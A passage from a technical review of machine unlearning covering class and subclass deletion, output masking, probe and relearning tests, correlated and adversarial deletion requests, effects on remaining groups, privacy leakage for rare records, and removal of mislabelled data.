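where $f$ is the deleted label and $q_j$ is the rescaled probability of label $j$. Suppose the original model gives a car photo a probability of 0.98 for "automobile" and 0.008 for "truck", with the other 0.012 spread over eight labels. Rescaling raises "truck" to 0.4. A retrained model might give it 0.9, in which case the two models agree on the label and disagree widely on the probability.

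Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found this kind of mismatch for both automobiles and frogs, with the retrained network favouring a few similar classes much more strongly than rescaling predicts. The slope formula may explain this. During training, each car photo lowers a wrong label's score in proportion to that label's current probability, so the score for "truck" is lowered most. This doesn't happen when the network is retrained without the car photos.

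Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues turned this into a test. They take the remaining class most similar to the deleted one, as measured with the retrained models, such as trucks when automobiles are deleted. They fit a simple rule that uses only the model's "truck" score to separate test images of trucks from those of other remaining classes, then count how many automobile images fall on the truck side. The table averages ten experiments, each deleting a different CIFAR-10 class. SalUn is a form of random relabelling that changes only the parameters most relevant to the forget set.

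| Model | Accuracy on remaining classes (%) | Accuracy on deleted class (%) | Deleted-class images on the neighbour's side (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 94.8 | 0 | 95.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 85.6 | 0 | 84.8 |
| Random relabelling | 84.7 | 0 | 49.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 90.3 | 14.1 | 28.2 |
| SCRUB | 91.1 | 0 | 10.2 |
| SalUn | 92.1 | 0 | 9.6 |

SalUn has zero accuracy on the deleted class and comes within four points of the reference on an ordinary membership inference test. But it assigns almost none of the deleted images to the classes that a retrained model assigns them to. Fine-tuning does much better on this neighbour test but loses nine points of accuracy on the remaining classes.

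Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues' own method trains the model towards rescaled probabilities that favour classes similar to the deleted one. Each probability is multiplied by $e^{\beta s_y}$, where $s_y$ measures the similarity between class $y$ and the deleted class. For automobiles, the neighbour score was 47% without this weighting ($\beta=0$) and 82% with $\beta=10$, compared with 90% for the retrained reference. At $\beta=20$ the score overshot to 99%, and accuracy on the remaining classes fell from 94% to 78%.

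The same problem appears in language models. In Wu and Lim's tests with bank customers' messages, SimNPO removed 78% as much probability from the deleted message types as retraining did, and RMU, which alters a model's internal representations, removed 72% as much. But SimNPO covered 56% of the distance to the reference and RMU only 4%, because RMU moved the probability to the wrong places. On a second dataset, one SimNPO setting removed too much probability, nearly twice as much as retraining did, and so ended up further from the reference than the do-nothing baseline.

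Relabeling the images as unrelated classes may also damage the rest of the model. Chen and colleagues argue that a model forced to call rabbits eagles has to rely on features that rodents and birds share, which harms its predictions for both. They instead make the smallest change to a rabbit image that flips the original model's prediction, and relabel the rabbit as the new predicted class. For 73% of the rabbits that went to the three main classes, this picks the same class as retraining.

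### Masking one output

Changing one parameter in a network's last layer can also reduce accuracy on the deleted class to zero, with much less computation. This layer computes the score for each label $j$ as $z_j=\mathbf{w}_j^T\mathbf{h}+b_j$, where $\mathbf{h}$ is the network's internal representation of the image, and $\mathbf{w}_j$ and $b_j$ are the label's parameters. Making $b_f$ very negative for the deleted label $f$ stops the model from ever predicting it. *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (2026) notes that this masking can leave the representation largely intact. The resulting probabilities are the same as the rescaled ones above, so masking also redistributes the deleted label's probability incorrectly.

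Many unlearning methods seem to do something similar without being designed to. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) let several methods change only the last layer of a CIFAR-10 network. Random relabelling still reached 0% accuracy on the deleted class and 93.4% on the remaining classes, compared with 92.9% on the remaining classes when it could change every layer. The restricted version's representations were all identical to the original model's.

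Gao and colleagues start their explanation from "neural collapse", a pattern that appears late in training. The representations of each class cluster tightly around their average, and the label's weight vector $\mathbf{w}_j$ aligns with that average. They prove that if the averages stay fixed, gradient ascent turns the deleted label's weight vector to point directly away from its class average. This reversal alone is enough to reduce accuracy on the deleted class to zero.

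To see what remains underneath, they used a linear probe. This means freezing the network, discarding its last layer and training a new one on all the data, including the deleted class. If the frozen representation still separates that class from the others, the new layer will recognise it. These are the results after deleting one CIFAR-10 class:

| Model | Accuracy on deleted class (%) | Accuracy on it with a new last layer (%) |
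|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| Retrained reference | 0 | 77.4 |
| Random relabelling | 0 | 92.5 |
| SalUn | 0 | 92.6 |
| SCRUB | 0 | 74.8 |

The retrained network had never seen the deleted class, but a probe could still identify that class 77% of the time using features learned from the other nine. Only the extra 15 points for random relabelling and SalUn are therefore evidence of leftover data. On CIFAR-100, the retrained network scored 85% on the one deleted class and the original only 75%, so high probe accuracy there could not distinguish a model that had kept the class from one that had never seen it.

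Gao and colleagues then propose methods that push probe accuracy well below the retrained network's. That may suit someone who wants a class to be hard to recover, but it goes too far if unlearning means matching a retrained model.

SalUn's choice of which parameters to update does not seem to help when deleting a whole class. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) compared updating the parameters SalUn selects as relevant, a random selection of the same size, and all parameters. All three methods reduced accuracy on the deleted class to 0%, but the class remained much easier to recover from the representation than after retraining, with no detectable difference between the methods.

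Another approach is to compare the representations directly. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, prove that two models can have identical outputs on every example and still represent the examples differently. (For example, if the last layer multiplies a feature by zero, that feature can take any value without affecting the output.) They retrained ten reference models with different seeds and measured how closely other models match them in how they arrange the deleted images, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. An eleventh retrained model scored 0.80, which serves as the noise floor. The original model scored 0.58 and SCRUB 0.52, so by this measure SCRUB was slightly further from retraining than the original model was. A method named Amnesiac scored 0.09. SCRUB and Amnesiac both had zero accuracy on the deleted class.

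Relearning tests measure how quickly a class comes back. Yong and colleagues fine-tune the unlearned model on a few deleted examples and count how many passes through those examples it needs to reach 90% accuracy on new images of the class. These tests also need a retrained model for comparison, because a recovery figure is hard to interpret without the figure for the same class after retraining. In *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026), one relearning attack on retrained CIFAR-10 networks recovered from 20% accuracy, for cats, to 89%, for ships. After unlearning by fine-tuning, the same attack recovered 95% for automobiles and 0.1% for deer, compared with 45% and 83% after retraining.

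How much a masked representation matters in practice depends partly on whether people can access the model's parameters. Anyone who has downloaded them can fit a new last layer with little compute, which is impossible for someone who can only send images to the model and read its answers. A masked model fails the formal definition of unlearning in both cases, since the definition compares whole models.

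### Partial classes and subclasses

Deleting only part of a class, such as 50 of the 250 "child" photos, leaves training examples for the label. The retrained reference still predicts it, so masking the output would clearly be an error. Accuracy on the deleted photos should fall somewhat, because the class is now smaller and some photos have lost their closest neighbours. How far it falls depends on which photos are deleted. Removing the 50 taken at one school may eliminate a kind of child photo that would still be represented after removing 50 at random.

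Subclass deletion removes one category within a broader label. The usual test bed is CIFAR-20, which groups the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 broader ones. *Decoupling the Class Label and the Target Concept in Machine Unlearning* (2024) lists the members of one of these, "vehicles 2", as lawn-mowers, rockets, streetcars, tanks and tractors. The model learns only the broad labels, and the task is to remove one subclass, such as rockets.

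A subclass is harder to isolate than a class because it has no output of its own. Suppressing the "vehicles 2" output would remove the rockets along with the tanks and tractors. The model's labels do not distinguish rockets from other vehicles in that class, so someone has to identify them, at least for the forget set.

It is also hard to predict how the retrained reference model will classify the deleted examples. *NOVO* (2025) reports weaker forgetting for subclasses than for single classes, because similar subclasses still lead the model to the right broad label. But rockets look little like tractors, which belong to the same vehicle class, and in *Towards Natural Machine Unlearning* (2024) a network retrained without rockets classified none of them as vehicles. Several unlearning methods also scored 0%, but their membership inference scores differed from the retrained network's 14.6,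 with SalUn at 7.0 and fine-tuning at 6.1.

The right accuracy for a deleted subclass can therefore lie anywhere from zero to nearly normal, depending on how closely its siblings resemble it. *On-the-go Forgetting without Explicit Unlearning via ERASE* (2026) describes the aim of conventional subclass unlearning as misclassifying the subclass. That aim suits rockets but would be wrong for a subclass with similar siblings.

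The same paper also reports accuracy on the siblings separately, which is useful. In CIFAR-20, a deleted subclass has four siblings among the 99 remaining subclasses. A method could lose all accuracy on these four and lower the overall accuracy on retained data by no more than about four points.

### When the model can read the label

The rule that retraining brings accuracy on a deleted class to zero applies to a model trained from scratch with labels that are arbitrary to it. A pretrained language model can draw on its earlier training and on the names of the options. Wu and Lim gave their models each message with a list of named and described message types, and a type stayed on the list even after its training messages were deleted. The retrained reference model started from the same pretrained model as the original, so it lacked only the deleted messages.

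On BANKING77, the collection of bank messages, the reference recognised 21% to 32% of the deleted messages when the types had names. When the types had codes instead, it recognised none and gave the deleted types less than 0.2% of the probability. Wu and Lim used a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and trained both the original and the reference afresh for the codes. The original still classified at least 95% of the same messages correctly, so it had no trouble learning the codes. The reference failed because it could no longer use the meaning of the names.

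The effect was larger on CLINC150, which covers 150 types of request in ten areas of everyday life. Each experiment there deleted eight types.

| Deleted set in CLINC150 | Reference accuracy with names | Reference accuracy with codes | Deletion displacement, names | Deletion displacement, codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 2 | 66.1% | 1 of 791 messages | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| Set 3 | 50.5% | 0 | 0.45 | 0.99 |
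| Set 6 | 78.1% | 0 | 0.21 | 1.00 |

Displacement here ranges from 0 to 1. With codes, deleting the class changes the model's answers almost as much as possible. With names, most of the change disappears in the third set, because the reference can infer most of the answers without the training messages.

The results also depend on the list of options. Wu and Lim kept the models fixed and shortened the BANKING77 list from 77 options to 12, four of which were the deleted types. The reference's accuracy on the deleted messages rose from 27% to 46% when the other eight options were close in meaning to the deleted types, and to 80% when they were random, presumably because a rough idea of what a name means is enough to rule out unrelated alternatives. Displacement fell from 0.61 to 0.15, and SimNPO's progress towards the reference fell from 59% to 32%.

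Residual recognition cannot fully explain that drop in progress. With codes, the reference recognised almost nothing on either short list, yet SimNPO's progress fell from 61% on the full list to 0% on the short list with similar options and 12% on the one with random options.

The name experiments used one small model and one assignment of codes per dataset, so the exact figures may not hold in other settings. Larger models probably have more residual recognition. With all 77 named options, the reference for a nine-billion-parameter model recognised 48% of the deleted messages from the first set, compared with 27% for the small model's reference.

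For a pretrained model, zero accuracy on a deleted class can be the wrong target. A method that reaches zero on the third CLINC150 set has moved away from the reference, because it has suppressed knowledge that the reference gets from pretraining and from the names. If the person making the request wants the model to stop recognising the concept, that is a separate goal, and retraining on the retain set would not achieve it.

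Researchers can also choose to make a model forget a concept in one dataset but not in another. *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models* (2025) does this with CLIP, a model that matches images to text. After unlearning, the model could no longer find the airplanes in CIFAR-10 but could still find those in ImageNet.

### Which requests are class deletions

Some real requests cover a whole class. For example, a shop may withdraw a product category and want its image classifier to stop suggesting it. Nobody's privacy is at stake, so the shop may only need to mask that class in the output, which takes almost no computation. The shop should still check which labels photos of the old products get, since the masked classifier will assign them to other classes.

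Deleting a class is more serious in a face recogniser whose labels are people's names. *Parameter-tuning-free data entry error unlearning with adaptive selective synaptic dampening* (2024) treats one person's face in such a system as a class to forget. Masking is a poor solution here because it removes the person's name from the output but may leave a representation that still picks out their face. If faces follow the same pattern as cars and trucks, even a properly retrained recogniser will give the person's photos the name of someone who looks similar, unless it can answer "unknown".

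Most personal deletion requests do not correspond to a whole class. A patient who withdraws from a skin cancer study may have contributed images of both harmless and cancerous moles, and a shopper's records cover many kinds of product. Deleting either person's data removes examples from several classes but leaves other people's examples in each.

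## Deleting records that belong together

A patient's scans or an author's novels are usually added to a training set together and removed together when someone requests deletion. This correlated deletion leaves every label in the training set, but it can remove nearly all the training data for one kind of input.

Suppose a skin cancer dataset has 10,000 images, 500 from each of twenty hospitals. Deleting 500 random images removes about 25 from each hospital. If one hospital withdraws, all 500 of its images are deleted. If that hospital had the same cameras and mix of patients as the others, retraining without its images will hardly change the model. If it was the only one with many dark-skinned patients, the retrained model will lack most of the images that showed how melanoma looks on dark skin.

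The gradient calculation for linear models suggested the same conclusion. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) reaches a similar result, in that its unlearning guarantee for a group request depends on the length of the sum of the members' contributions.

Deleting all of a person's records does not necessarily remove a whole region of the data. *Label Smoothing Improves Machine Unlearning* (2024) deletes all the photos of 82 celebrities from a collection of 8,192. If those 82 are a fair sample of the collection, the deletion is still random across people, and the remaining photos have about the same mix of ages and hair colours as before.

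### Who asks, and what they know

Cianfarani and Cohen study how much damage deletion requests can do, depending on what the people who make them know. They call whoever chooses the deletions a "requester" and give each one a budget, the maximum number of records it may delete.

A requester is *adaptive* if its later requests can depend on how the model changed after earlier ones. In one of their examples, Alice tries a chatbot whose developer carries out every deletion request immediately. She sees no reason to request a deletion at first, but a few weeks later, after other people's deletions, the model starts reproducing her personal information and she asks for its removal. The company that has Bob's data instead collects all requests in advance, processes them together and then publishes the model's parameters. If the published model reproduces Bob's data, he can no longer do anything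 about it.

A requester is *collective* if it can act on knowledge of the full training set. Participants in a medical study who don't know each other can only go by their own record and the model's behaviour. Members of a romance writers' guild, by contrast, can hold a vote and all request deletion together. Formally, an individual requester gives each record a score $s$ and always deletes the remaining record with the highest score:

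$$u_t=\underset{(x,y)}{\arg\max}\ s\big((x,y),\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{t-1}\big).$$

Here $u_t$ is the record deleted in round $t$, and $\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{t-1}$ are the models released so far. (A nonadaptive requester sees only $\theta_0$.) The score can depend on other people's records only through the released models. Any requester that does not fit this description is collective.

The definition therefore depends on the information behind each request, not on whether the people making the requests are connected to each other. If a thousand strangers each ask for deletion because the model is very confident about their data, their requests count as individual, even if they all live in the same town.

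The guild's vote resembles a "data strike", in which people withhold their data from a technology company to pressure it. Earlier researchers simulated strikes against recommender systems, using simple assumptions about who would join. Cianfarani and Cohen look for the worst case instead, so their requesters try to raise the model's error as much as they can. Most people who want their data erased have no such aim, so the results indicate how much damage deletions could do rather than predict the effect of ordinary requests.

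### When only complete removal counts

Cianfarani and Cohen's theory uses a very simple learning task. The population consists of $m$ subpopulations, and subpopulation $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of it. All members of a subpopulation are identical and share a label, 0 or 1, chosen by a coin toss. The training set contains $n_i$ identical records from subpopulation $i$, where $n_i$ is random with an average of $p_iN$, and $N$ is the expected size of the training set.

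Because the labels are assigned by coin toss, one subpopulation's label gives no information about another's. The best a learner can do is memorise the labels it has seen and guess the rest. Its error is then zero on subpopulations in the training set and one half on the others. Unlearning here means full retraining, so any loss of accuracy comes from the deletions and not from a faulty unlearning method.

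One remaining copy is enough to show the learner the label, so a set of deletions adds an error of

$$\frac12\sum_{i\in C}p_i,$$

where $C$ is the set of subpopulations that the deletions removed completely.

In the resulting knapsack problem, each subpopulation is an item whose weight is its number of copies $n_i$ and whose value is its share $p_i$, and the budget is the capacity of the bag. As an invented example, take a budget of 100 deletions and these four subpopulations:

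| Subpopulation | Copies in the training set | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 30% |
| B | 50 | 25% |
| C | 50 | 22% |
| D | 60 | 23% |

A requester that starts with the largest subpopulation, A, uses 70 deletions on it, and the remaining 30 are too few to delete all of another. The error rises by 15 percentage points. Deleting B and C instead takes exactly 100 deletions and raises the error by 23.5 points. Deleting 100 of the 230 records at random would almost certainly leave some records from all four subpopulations, so the error would not rise.

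A collective requester knows the number of copies and can solve this problem exactly, given enough computing time. An individual requester knows the shares but not the number of copies, so it faces a "stochastic" knapsack problem, in which an item's weight becomes known only once the item is in the knapsack.

### What knowing the dataset is worth

A case with two subpopulations shows how much this knowledge can matter. Each makes up half the population, and the budget is $N/2$, the average number of copies of each. When $N$ is large, each subpopulation has about a one-half chance of fitting within the budget, independently of the other. Deleting both is practically impossible. Deleting one makes the learner guess on half the population, which adds an error of $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac14$.

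The collective requester goes for the smaller subpopulation. It fails only if both are too large, which happens a quarter of the time, so its expected added error is

$$\frac34\cdot\frac14=\frac{3}{16}.$$

The individual requester has to pick one without knowing which is smaller, and succeeds half the time:

$$\frac12\cdot\frac14=\frac18.$$

The ratio of the two, which Cianfarani and Cohen call the collectivity gap, is $3/2$. They prove that the gap can be at least this large, and leave open how much larger it can get.

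The gap depends on two details of the example. First, the total size of the training set varies, so both subpopulations can be too large for the budget at once. If the total were fixed at $N$, the smaller one would always fit, and the ratio would be 2. Second, the budget is close to the size of a subpopulation. With $N=20{,}000$, each subpopulation has 10,000 copies on average, give or take about 100. A budget of 10,500 would nearly always cover either one, and a budget of 9,500 would almost never cover either, so knowing which was smaller would barely help.

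Adaptivity matters less in this theory. When unlearning means full retraining, a collective requester gains nothing by watching the model, because it can work out the best set of deletions in advance. An individual requester can gain a little. It sees accuracy drop when it eliminates a subpopulation, so it learns how many deletions that took and how many are left. The largest gain from adaptivity that Cianfarani and Cohen found by computer search was an increase of about 6.4% in the expected added error.

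### Deleting 9,000 images from CIFAR-10

Real images don't come in identical copies, and nobody can compute the most harmful deletions for a real dataset. Cianfarani and Cohen therefore tested rules of thumb on an image network trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images. Each requester deleted 9,000 images (36%) in batches of 1,000. The researchers retrained the network after each batch and averaged the results over four trials.

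Their main requester ranks images by Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much each member of a team contributes. For image $j$ in a training set $D$ of $n$ images, it is

$$\phi_j=\frac1n\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{j\}}\frac{h(S\cup\{j\})-h(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}},$$

where $h(S)$ is the test accuracy of a model trained on $S$. In words, it is the average gain in accuracy from adding the image to a smaller training set, over all the smaller sets to which it could be added. Computing it exactly would take an impossible number of training runs. Cianfarani and Cohen instead computed it for a simpler classifier, which labels an image by its ten nearest neighbours in the network's internal representation.

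They compared several requesters:

| Order of deletion | Test accuracy after 9,000 deletions |
|---|---|
| Random | 83.2% |
| Highest Shapley value first | 81.6% |
| Highest Shapley value first, recomputed as images are deleted | 62.7% |

Of two other requesters, one started with the images that the model classified most confidently, and the other with those most exposed to a membership inference attack. Both did about as much damage as random deletion, whether or not they were adaptive. The fixed Shapley ranking was only slightly more harmful than random deletion, but recomputing it lowered accuracy by another 19 points.

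This is consistent with the theorem that a collective requester gains nothing from adaptivity, because the theorem is about the best possible requester, and the Shapley requester is not the best possible. The simple learning task suggests why adaptivity helps the Shapley requester. All copies of a subpopulation share its value equally, so each copy has a Shapley value of $p_i/(2n_i)$. A large subpopulation with many copies can therefore rank the same as a small one with few, and a requester following a fixed ranking does not necessarily delete all of one before starting on the next. Deleting one of two copies doubles the value of the other, so a requester that recomputes the values will delete it too. Something similar may happen with the images, with each round of deletions directing the next to groups that are already depleted.

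A drop to 62.7% also doesn't require an elaborate ranking. Each CIFAR-10 class has about 2,500 images in this training set, so 9,000 deletions could remove three whole classes and more than half of a fourth. Test accuracy would then be at most 70%, because the model would get every image in the three missing classes wrong.

The experiment provides little evidence about the value of collective knowledge. To build an individual version of the Shapley requester, Cianfarani and Cohen computed each image's value against a separate set of 25,000 images, so that the score did not depend on the training set. This requester did less damage than random deletion. They attribute this to the noisy estimate from using a single separate set, and they cite earlier work suggesting that a requester with a better estimate could do more damage than random deletion.

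The damage also depended on the unlearning method. Random relabelling showed broadly the same pattern as retraining. With SCRUB, accuracy fell only slightly or not at all, and the fixed Shapley order did not seem to lower accuracy even after 9,000 deletions. The adaptive order did more harm than the fixed one after about 3,000 deletions, but much less than it did with retraining.

Cianfarani and Cohen suggest that SCRUB may be more resistant to adaptive requesters. This would help the company running the model, but it is a warning sign for unlearning because the retrained reference lost a great deal of accuracy under the adaptive order. A model that keeps its accuracy after the same deletions has not matched the reference and may still be using what it learned from the deleted images.

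The authors call their results a proof of concept. They used one network and one dataset, and their approximate Shapley values may hide part of the true effect. They also assumed that the company does nothing in response, although it could collect new data to replace what it lost.

### Worse accuracy for people who stay

When many members of a group delete their data, the model may work worse for the members who remain. *Group-robust Machine Unlearning* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2025) tested this by deleting data from one group at a time. Each group was defined by a label and a personal attribute. In FairFace, a collection of face photos, the network predicts age, and the group was African American people aged 20 to 29. The table shows the network's accuracy on new photos of that group and on the whole test set.

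| Share of the group deleted | Group accuracy, original (%) | Group accuracy, retrained (%) | Overall accuracy, original (%) | Overall accuracy, retrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71.6 | 69.0 | 57.2 | 57.0 |
| 50% | 71.2 | 58.7 | 57.2 | 56.5 |
| 90% | 69.0 | 37.1 | 56.6 | 56.0 |

Deleting 90% of the group nearly halved the network's accuracy on that group, while overall accuracy fell by 0.6 points. A benchmark that reported only overall accuracy would have shown almost none of this drop. The group's accuracy probably fell because most of the remaining photos of African American people showed other ages, so the network learned to favour those ages for them.

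The size of the group matters too. De Min and colleagues trained a network to tell whether people in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos, are blond. Blond men made up 0.8% of the training data. After 90% of them were deleted and the network was retrained, its accuracy on new photos of blond men fell from 41% to 25%. Women who are not blonde made up 44% of the data. Deleting 90% of them still left thousands of their photos, and had only a mild effect on the network's accuracy on this group.

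Spreading the requests over more groups makes the deletion more like a random one. When De Min and colleagues deleted half the photos from each of 25 FairFace groups, accuracy on those groups fell by about 6 points. The drop was about 12 points when the deleted photos all came from one group, even though there were fewer of them.

The drop in group accuracy is not a flaw in any unlearning method, since the retrained reference has it as well. A method could match the reference perfectly and still leave the group with a much worse model. De Min and colleagues therefore propose changing how the model is retrained. They show the network photos from each group more often, by the factor

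$$\alpha_g=\frac{\text{photos of group } g\text{ before deletion}}{\text{photos of group } g\text{ after deletion}},$$

up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. If 90% of a group is gone, the network sees each remaining photo about ten times as often, relative to photos from untouched groups. This raised the FairFace group's accuracy from 58.7% to 69.6% after half its photos were deleted, and from 37.1% to 53.9% after 90% were.

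Reweighting requires knowing which group each photo belongs to, and it can't restore the variety lost when photos are deleted. The smallest group in Waterbirds, a collection of bird photos, has 56 images. Deleting 90% of them left about six, and reweighting raised the group's accuracy only from 41.7% to 43.0%, compared with 55.9% before the deletion. De Min and colleagues think the network overfits to the few remaining images because it sees them so often.

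They also judge unlearning methods against the reweighted model. This target differs from the ordinary retrained reference because the training recipe has changed as well as the data. A benchmark that adopts it tests whether a method can both forget the data and protect the group.

Some unlearning methods seemed to protect the group without reweighting. After a 90% deletion from small FairFace groups, SCRUB's accuracy on them was 56%, compared with 31% for the retrained reference. De Min and colleagues suspect that SCRUB had forgotten less, which also fits its resistance to Cianfarani and Cohen's requesters. Comparing a model's accuracy on the forgotten photos with its accuracy on new photos of the same group can help check this, because a model that does much better on the forgotten photos probably still retains information from them. For the retrained FairFace network, the two accuracies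 differed by no more than 1.5 percentage points at both 50% and 90% deletion.

### Deletions can create a bias

Concentrated deletions can also teach a model a false association. In *Unlearning Under Imbalance*, Orsingher, De Min and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, FAIRGET, to study this in models that answer questions about images. It has 4,000 fictitious people with artificial faces and invented details such as income and political orientation. They trained models on half of these people and kept the other half to test for bias. They balanced the details across age, gender and ethnicity, so that before any deletions a person's face gives almost no information about their politics.

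Orsingher and colleagues then deleted half of the data on right-wing men, which made right-wing views less common among the remaining men than among the women. They measured the resulting bias as the percentage-point difference between how often the model predicted the attribute for new faces in one demographic group and in the others. A model whose predictions do not depend on the group scores 0.

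| Model and deleted group | Gap, original | Gap, retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, right-wing men | 4.3 | 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, adults with low net worth | 4.4 | 17.7 |
| Idefics3-8B, right-wing men | 7.1 | 22.0 |
| Idefics3-8B, adults with low net worth | 0.8 | 13.0 |

Retraining itself introduced the bias in all four cases, so the benchmark's goals of matching the retrained model and avoiding bias conflict. Its summary score is the average of six distances, five from the retrained model on measurements of forgetting and retention, and one from zero on the bias measurement. A perfect score is 0, but on the first row's task, a method that copied the retrained model exactly would score $30.4/6\approx5.1$ because of its bias. No unlearning method did better than 8.1, so the bias term did not decide the outcome here.

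FAUN, the method Orsingher and colleagues propose, reduced the bias gap to 0.2. But the model it produced still correctly answered 35% of the questions about the people it was meant to forget, compared with 17% for the retrained model and 75% for the original. A small bias gap therefore doesn't mean that the model has forgotten the data.

In *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning*, Haruna, Dauda and colleagues (2026) stopped CLIP from using the label "young woman". Its accuracy on old women rose by 61 to 71 percentage points, because it had been labelling most of them as young. They removed no training data, so the experiment is more like masking one output of a classifier than removing a group from the dataset.

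People who stay can also lose privacy. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that for some tasks, even with perfect retraining, a few people can reconstruct almost the whole dataset by deleting their own records one at a time and watching the results. As a simple example, if someone who earns more than a published median salary withdraws, the new median can be another person's exact salary.

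### Poorer forgetting for people who leave

People who ask for deletion face a different risk, that the model keeps traces of their data. Wei, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, argue that random forget sets underestimate this risk for people with unusual records. They use "minority" to mean any rare value in the data, not necessarily a demographic group.

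One of their datasets is a collection of emails from the energy company Enron, many of which contain phone numbers. The Houston area code, 713, appears 135,307 times, while the rarest, 484, appears once. A random forget set will contain many Houston numbers and hardly any rare ones. Wei and colleagues trained language models on samples of these emails and compared three forget sets of the same size, each 1% of the training data:

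- **Random** emails.
- **Canary** emails, which are the same random emails with the area code changed to the rarest one before training.
- **Minority** emails, which are real emails with the rarest area codes.

The canary set is the most informative comparison because it differs from the random set only in area code. The retain set is identical, so the retrained reference is the same model for both. Deleting the random emails removes only some of the emails with common area codes, while deleting the canary emails leaves almost none with their area code.

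To measure what is left after unlearning, they ran membership inference attacks and calculated

$$\text{leakage}=\frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}.$$

The AUC is the probability that the attack gives a forgotten email a higher score than an email the model never saw. Leakage is zero when the attack does equally well on the unlearned and retrained models. A positive value means that the model still shows traces of the emails, and a negative value means that unlearning overshot. These are the results for GPT-2, a small language model, with an attack based on the loss:

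| Method | Random | Canary | Minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing baseline | 0.190 | 0.283 | 0.340 |
| Random relabelling | 0.118 | 0.191 | 0.210 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.089 | 0.140 | 0.127 |
| SCRUB | 0.167 | 0.251 | 0.321 |
| Retraining only the last layers | 0.027 | 0.080 | 0.124 |

Every method leaked more for the canary and minority emails than for the random ones. Wei and colleagues report differences of at least 20% in most combinations of method, attack, dataset and model.

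The top row shows that much of the difference existed before any unlearning, because the original model had memorised the minority emails more strongly. Random relabelling removed about 38% of the leakage for both random and minority emails. Gradient ascent removed a larger share for minority emails than for random ones (63% compared with 53%), while retraining the last layers removed a smaller share (64% compared with 86%). The same method often leaves more leakage for minority emails, and the remaining leakage is what matters to someone whose phone number is in the data. But these results don't show that unlearning methods generally work less well on rare records.

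The pattern was less regular for Llama-2 7B, a larger model. SCRUB's leakage under the same attack rose from 0.059 for random emails to 0.170 for minority emails. But gradient ascent overshot on all three sets, and it overshot most on the random one, where leakage was −0.562, compared with −0.464 for the minority emails. Wei and colleagues recommend running all three forget sets and reporting the largest leakage in either direction. For gradient ascent on this model, the largest leakage was on the random set.

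## Deleting or correcting wrong labels and corrupted data

When people withdraw accurate records, a retrained model usually loses a little accuracy because it has less to learn from. Removing wrongly labeled records should raise accuracy. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022) tested both kinds of deletion on CIFAR-10 in *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning*, each time removing 4,000 of the 40,000 training images. When they deleted random, correctly labeled images and retrained, the error on new images rose from 8.4% to 9.3%. When they mislabeled 4,000 random images and then deleted them, the error fell from 14.3% to 8.8%.

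The target accuracy on the forget set changes too. When researchers score against the wrong labels, a model that has learned those labels gets a high score, but a good retrained model gets a low one because it predicts the correct labels for most of the images.

### A vote among 100 images

Suppose a training set contains 100 nearly identical photos of dogs, and 60 of them are mislabeled "cat". The model cannot distinguish the photos, so it assigns the majority label, "cat", to all of them and to new photos of this kind.

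| Change to the training set | Wrong labels left | Right labels left | Retrained model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | Cat |
| Delete 60 photos at random | About 24 | About 16 | Cat |
| Delete 15 mislabelled photos | 45 | 40 | Cat |
| Delete 21 mislabelled photos | 39 | 40 | Dog |
| Correct 11 labels | 49 | 51 | Dog |

Random deletion tends to remove right and wrong labels in proportion, so a wrong majority usually survives. If 60 of 100 photos are mislabeled, deleting 60 photos at random leaves a majority of correct labels only about 3% of the time, while deleting 21 of the mislabeled photos always does.

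With $w$ wrong labels and $r$ right ones, an engineer has to delete more than $w-r$ mislabelled photos to give the right label a majority, or correct more than half that number, because each correction both removes a vote for the wrong label and adds one for the right label. If the engineer finds only 15 mislabelled photos, deleting them leaves the wrong label ahead by 45 to 40, but correcting them gives "dog" a majority of 55 to 45.

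False alarms make deletion less effective. If the engineer deletes 30 photos and six of them had the right label, 36 wrong labels remain against 34 right ones, and the model still predicts "cat". Deleting only the 24 mislabeled photos would have left 40 right labels against 36 wrong ones and fixed the error.

Correction has its own limits. Somebody has to know the right label, and the photo stays in the training set, so correction does not help a person who wants the photo gone. (The law also treats rectification and erasure as separate requests.)

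The example also shows a problem for benchmarks. The reference model, retrained without 15 mislabelled photos, still predicts "cat", just as the original model does. The do-nothing baseline therefore matches the reference's predicted labels perfectly without fixing anything.

Real networks can memorise a single image with its wrong label, even if most similar images are labelled correctly. Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, distinguish errors by how much they have in common. Random wrong labels share no pattern, so a network can only fit them one by one. If the errors follow a pattern, the network can learn it and apply it to new images.

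### The interclass confusion test

Goel and colleagues built their 2022 test around errors with a pattern. It has five steps:

1. Choose two classes, such as cats and dogs, and take an equal number of training images from each.
2. Swap the labels of these images, so that the chosen cats become "dogs" and the chosen dogs become "cats".
3. Train the original model on the whole training set, including the swapped images.
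4. Run the unlearning method with exactly the swapped images as the forget set, and train the retrained reference without them.
5. Count how often each model still mistakes one class for the other.

The last step uses what Goel and colleagues call the targeted error:

$$\text{targeted error}=\frac{C_{A,B}+C_{B,A}}{|S_A|+|S_B|}$$

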